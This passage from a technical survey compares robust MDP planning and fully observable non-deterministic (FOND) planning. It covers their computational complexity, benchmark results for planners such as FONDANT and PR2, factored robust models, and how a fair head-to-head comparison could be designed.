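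The last of their variations replaces the single probability model with a short list of models. Some days there is a rail strike, an accident on the motorway, or both, and the commuter doesn't know in advance. Randour and colleagues want one plan that arrives, with probability 95%, within 40 minutes if there is no strike, within 50 if there is only a strike, and within 75 if there are both. Their plan is to wait at the station at most twice, then run home and take the car, and to leave the motorway for a longer road after failing twice to make progress. One of the four possible situations holds for the whole journey, so early failures are evidence about which one it is. A robust planner that assumes fresh worst-case probabilities at every step can't use that evidence, so it performs worse on average than this plan.

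## How much computing does each approach need?

Any of these methods solves the robot's problem instantly, because it has only three states. On larger problems, the amount of computing depends first on how the modeller represents the problem. The modeller can list every state, with its actions and their outcomes, or describe the states by variables, as FOND planners do with atoms. With n yes-or-no variables there are up to 2ⁿ states. At a million states a second, a program would need about one second to process all 2ⁿ states for 20 variables, 18 minutes for 30 and nearly 13 days for 40.

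Researchers on robust MDPs usually measure computing work against the number of listed states, while researchers on FOND planning measure it against the length of the problem's description in variables. The same amount of work can look modest by the first measure and enormous by the second.

### What the theory guarantees

If the modeller lists N states, the backward computation for strong plans takes at most N rounds, each of which checks every action in every state. Its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

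The test for reaching the goal almost surely in a robust MDP takes polynomial time when the sets of allowed probabilities are defined by linear inequalities or by a limit on the L1, L2 or L∞ distance from an estimate. Asadi and colleagues (2025) prove that their algorithm needs at most about N³ answers to its two yes-or-no questions, because growing one set of states takes at most N rounds of N questions each, and the algorithm can delete states at most N times. Each answer takes polynomial time for these sets. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest single difference.

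Exact worst-case probabilities seem to be harder. In August 2026, Asadi and colleagues studied them for parity goals, a general form that covers both reaching a state and tasks without an end. They show that deciding whether the value is at least λ is in both NP and coNP, so either answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A plan proves a yes, and a choice of probabilities by the environment proves a no. The problem is also at least as hard as solving stochastic parity games, for which nobody knew a polynomial algorithm when the paper appeared. Their algorithm may in theory go through every plan, or 59,049 plans for 10 states with 3 actions each.

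Discounting makes exact values easier to find. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) proves that a planner can compute worst-case discounted costs in strongly polynomial time if the uncertainty sets limit the L1 or L∞ distance and the discount factor γ is fixed. "Strongly" means that the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities have. But the bound on how often the planner changes its plan contains the factor log(1 − γ)/log γ, which is about 22 at γ = 0.9, 458 at 0.99 and 6,904 at 0.999. This factor grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the result doesn't carry over to reaching a goal at undiscounted cost.

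L2 sets are harder because they introduce square roots. The earlier action has outcomes with costs to go of 10, 4 and 0 and estimated probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so its expected cost is 4.6. With an L1 distance of up to 0.1, the environment can move 0.05 of probability from the lowest-cost outcome to the highest-cost one, which raises the expected cost to exactly 5.1. With an L2 distance of up to 0.1, the worst expected cost is 4.6 + 0.1 × √(152/3), or about 5.31. The cost of a whole plan can then be a sum of many different roots. Nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for comparing such a sum exactly with a threshold, a problem that dates from 1976, and Asadi and colleagues prove that the robust problem is at least as hard. Approximate answers are still easy to compute, because each round of value iteration shrinks the largest possible error by the factor γ.

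Aminof and colleagues report in *FONDANT* that strong planning and best-effort planning are both EXPTIME-complete for problems described by atoms. Both can therefore be solved in at most exponential time, but every algorithm for them takes exponential time on some problems.

| Question | Form of the problem | Computing needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach the goal almost surely in a robust MDP? | Listed states | Polynomial, with at most about N³ yes-or-no questions | Asadi and colleagues, 2025 |
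| Is the worst-case probability of a parity goal at least λ? | Listed states | In NP and coNP, at least as hard as stochastic parity games | Asadi and colleagues, August 2026 |
| What is the worst-case discounted cost with L1 or L∞ sets and a fixed γ? | Listed states | Strongly polynomial | Asadi and colleagues, on discounting |
| Is that cost at least λ with L2 sets? | Listed states | At least as hard as comparing sums of square roots | Asadi and colleagues, on discounting |
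| Is there a strong plan? | Variables | EXPTIME-complete | Aminof and colleagues |
| Which plan is best-effort? | Variables | EXPTIME-complete | Aminof and colleagues |

Some entries in this table are "polynomial" and others "EXPTIME-complete" because some problems list every state and others describe the states with variables. If a modeller adds the probability interval [0, 1] to every effect in a FOND description, only strong plans reach the goal almost surely under the worst-case probabilities, so the robust question is at least as hard as strong planning. It takes at most exponential time, because a planner can list all 2ⁿ states and run the polynomial algorithm on the list. Deciding whether some plan is certain to reach the goal is therefore EXPTIME-complete in both approaches when variables describe the states.

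### Robust planners on listed states

Asadi and colleagues tested their yes-or-no algorithm on 432 instances. Half were versions of Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a slippery grid of 10 by 10 to 80 by 80 cells. The other half came from QComp, a public collection of probabilistic models, and had at most 10,000 states. They compared their algorithm with the program of Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), which computes exact long-run averages by building the stochastic game explicitly. That program can answer the same question, because if each step at the goal earns 1 and every other step earns 0, the average is 1 exactly when the agent reaches the goal almost surely. Each program had 60 seconds per instance.

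| Uncertainty sets | Instances | Solved by the yes-or-no algorithm | Solved by the long-run average program |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 144 | 143 | 38 |
| L∞ | 144 | 140 | 43 |
| L2 | 144 | 143 | Cannot handle them |
| All | 432 | 426 | 81 |

The totals of 426 and 81 overstate the difference, because the long-run average program works only on sets with a finite number of corners and L2 sets have infinitely many. Of the 288 instances that both could attempt, the yes-or-no algorithm solved 283 and the long-run average program solved 81. On the instances that both solved, the yes-or-no algorithm took about 0.1 seconds on average and the long-run average program took more than 6. The yes-or-no algorithm is faster partly because its problem is easier, since the long-run average program has to compute a number.

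Some of the uncertainty sets were also very large. The distance limits went up to 0.5, 1 or 1.5. With an L∞ limit of 1, the environment can make any one of an action's outcomes certain. Such instances resemble strong planning more than planning with probabilities estimated from data.

The computing needed for exact values depends more on the number of possible outcomes per action than on the number of states. If an action has 20 possible outcomes, each with a probability between 0 and 0.1, the set of allowed probability distributions has 184,756 corners, one for each way of giving 0.1 to ten of the outcomes. With two outcomes, the set has at most two corners. A planner that reduces the problem to a stochastic game must write out a move for each corner, whereas the August 2026 algorithm works directly with the inequalities that define the set.

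Asadi and colleagues compared the new algorithm with the game reduction on three families of problems, with a limit of 120 seconds. In Garnet (random MDPs) and Inventory (ordering stock for a warehouse), the number of outcomes per action grows roughly with the square root of the number of states. The reduction ran out of time at a few hundred states, while the new algorithm reached about 1,200 on Inventory. On the largest problems the reduction could finish, the new algorithm was 10 to 100 times faster. But on Frozen Lake, where a move has at most three outcomes, the reduction was about ten times faster and handled grids of more than 10,000 cells.

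Planners that accept a small known error can solve much larger problems. Meggendorfer and colleagues tested their program, which computes lower and upper bounds without building the game, against an older one by Chatterjee and colleagues on Frozen Lake grids. On one version of a 15 by 15 grid, their program took 2 seconds, while the older program had not finished after 15 minutes. On a 100 by 100 grid, their program took 6 to 12 seconds, while the older program needed 200 seconds just to build one of the games. Some of the difference comes from the programming languages, since the newer program is written in Java and the older one in Python. Some also comes from the input, because the older program has to list every corner of a set of possible probabilities that the newer one describes by a centre and a distance.

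Guaranteeing a bound on the error adds little to the running time. On four models with 20,736 to 217,155 states, the new program took 52 to 88 seconds and PRISM, which gives no error bound, took 25 to 111. Each was faster on two of the models, and the new program took at most 2.2 times as long as PRISM.

Worst-case bounds predict all of these running times poorly. In 2025, Asadi and colleagues tested two algorithms on the task of alternating forever between two resources. The one with the better theoretical bound solved 120 of 135 instances, while the simpler one solved all 135. In the experiments on discounted costs, four standard problems with up to 256 states needed at most a few dozen changes of plan. Only a chain that the researchers had designed to be slow needed a number of changes proportional to its length.

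### FOND planners on states described by atoms

Aminof and colleagues ran FONDANT, PR2 and FOND-SAT on 222 problems from eight domains, with 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per problem. In two domains, they first removed outcomes in which an action simply fails, such as a tyre change that doesn't work. Without this change, no problem in one of these domains and only 3 of 15 in the other would have had a strong plan. After it, 213 of the 222 problems had one.

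| | FONDANT | PR2 | FOND-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong plans found, out of 213 | 213 | 204 | 162 |
| Proofs that no strong plan exists, out of 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Longest time for a plan it found | 12.2 s | 802.7 s | 1,311.8 s |

On the nine problems without a strong plan, FONDANT finished within 4 seconds. PR2 ran out of time on four of them. On the other five, it finished searching up to a built-in limit on the kind of plan it considers, which doesn't rule out a plan beyond that limit. FOND-SAT ran out of time on all nine.

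On the 204 problems that FONDANT and PR2 both solved, FONDANT took 0.50 seconds on average and PR2 took 24.1 seconds. Two domains account for nearly all of PR2's total time.

| Domain | Problems both solved | FONDANT, mean time | PR2, mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle tireworld | 32 | 0.80 s | 129.6 s |
| Doors | 14 | 0.19 s | 52.3 s |
| Zenotravel | 15 | 2.32 s | 1.05 s |
| Miner | 51 | 0.41 s | 0.20 s |
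| The other four | 92 | 0.20 s | 0.13 s |

PR2 was faster than FONDANT in six of the eight domains, mostly by a fraction of a second that FONDANT spends on preparation before its search starts. PR2 would be the better choice for many small problems, but it might not find a plan for a large one within half an hour.

Aminof and colleagues also made larger versions of the problems. In the doors domain, FONDANT took about 0.2 seconds at every size and needed only 34 to 46 rounds, while PR2's time rose to 1,164 seconds. FONDANT's work depends on how many minimal states it has to store, which hardly increased with longer corridors. Zenotravel was harder for both programs. With more than about 20 cities, each needed tens to hundreds of seconds, and with 36 cities only FONDANT found a plan.

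For best-effort planning, FONDANT solved 46 of the 47 problems published with BeSyftP, the program of De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, while BeSyftP solved 34. On the 34 problems that both solved, FONDANT took 0.30 seconds on average and BeSyftP 75.0, and the two programs always agreed on whether a strong plan, only a weak plan or neither existed. BeSyftP was faster on seven small test problems, taking 0.06 seconds to FONDANT's 0.24. BeSyftP also accepts goals about the order of events, which FONDANT doesn't, so the comparison covers only the simplest tasks BeSyftP can handle.

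### Robust problems described by variables

A robust planner can't simply copy FONDANT's way of grouping states. Suppose each of the 20 lamps from the earlier example adds its own amount to the cost of a step while it is on. The minimal state {at-S} still covers every combination of lamps, but the cost to go from S can have more than a million different values, depending on which lamps are on.

The probabilities can take little storage even when the number of states is large. A system with four variables of 32 values each has about a million states, so a full table of transition intervals would need about 1.1 trillion entries for each action. If each variable's next value depends on only two of the current values, four small tables with 131,072 entries in total are enough. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (November 2026) uses such tables for interval models that stand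 in for continuous systems, because the storage needed for a full table limits how finely a modeller can divide the system into cells.

Small tables make the worst probabilities harder to find, though. Suppose two robots try separate ramps at the same time, each with a success probability anywhere in [0.1, 0.9], and the cost is 10 if exactly one of them gets up. The expected cost is highest when one probability is 0.9 and the other is 0.1. Exactly one robot then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the expected cost is 8.2. A planner that lists the four joint outcomes separately would give each an interval of [0.01, 0.81]. The sorting procedure would then put a total probability of 0.98 on the two bad outcomes, for an expected cost of 9.8, although no pair of ramps can produce those probabilities. The exact calculation multiplies the unknown probabilities together, and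 with n such variables the worst case may be at any of the 2ⁿ combinations of their extreme values.

Delgado, Sanner and de Barros addressed this problem in *Efficient Solutions to Factored MDPs with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (2011). One of their methods approximates the cost to go by a weighted sum of small functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. This suits the lamps, whose contributions add up. According to *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021), the method shortens the list of constraints that the planner must check, which lets it find heuristic solutions to problems whose number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The 2021 paper solves such problems exactly, but for the most favourable probabilities in the set, which a learning agent uses to decide what to explore.

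*Real-Time Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Probabilities* (Delgado, de Barros and colleagues, 2016) extended planning by simulated journeys to these models. Exact worst-case solutions came in 2025, when *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* gave methods that find optimal robust policies for sets defined by linear inequalities. In the paper's experiments, these methods were markedly more accurate, as one would expect from the example of the two robots.

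The largest listed models that Meggendorfer and colleagues solved have just over a million states, about the number that 20 yes-or-no variables can describe. The heuristic methods can handle more states because they never list them, but they then lack the error bounds available for the listed models.

### Running both kinds of planner on the same problems

None of these experiments ran a robust planner and a FOND planner on the same task. Mausam and colleagues did run MBP and GPT on the same problems for HybPlan, but those problems had exact probabilities.

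*Bridging the Gap Between Probabilistic Model Checking and Probabilistic Planning* (Klauck, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) is a useful precedent because it compares programs from two neighbouring fields. The researchers wrote translators between the fields' input languages, then ran three model checkers and two planners on the combined problems to find the highest probability of reaching a goal. Programs generally did better on their own field's problems, although in some domains a program from the other field matched the best. Many of the model checkers' problems consist of several nearly independent copies of one component, which model checkers store very compactly. Planners work best with states made of true-or-false facts, and numeric variables slowed them down after translation. The order in which a file defines its variables could also greatly change a model checker's running time.

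A comparison of robust and FOND planners would therefore need problems from both sides, each translated into the other's form. It would also need a question that has the same answer for both kinds of planner. Whether a plan is certain to reach the goal is such a question if the probability intervals all have positive lower bounds, which matches strong cyclic planning, or are all [0, 1], which matches strong planning.

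Another difficulty is that every action in the FOND benchmarks costs 1, as Pereira and colleagues noted, so a robust planner spends time minimising cost but can save only steps. The testers would have to add varied costs and intervals, then record each plan's worst-case cost as well as the time taken to find it. Running times alone would not show whether a planner had chosen the ramp or the detour.

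Timing should also start at the same point for every program. The times that Meggendorfer and colleagues report exclude reading the input and building the model, while FONDANT's include its preparation, which takes most of its time on small problems. A robust planner that has to turn 30 variables into a list of a billion states could take longer to build the model than to solve it.
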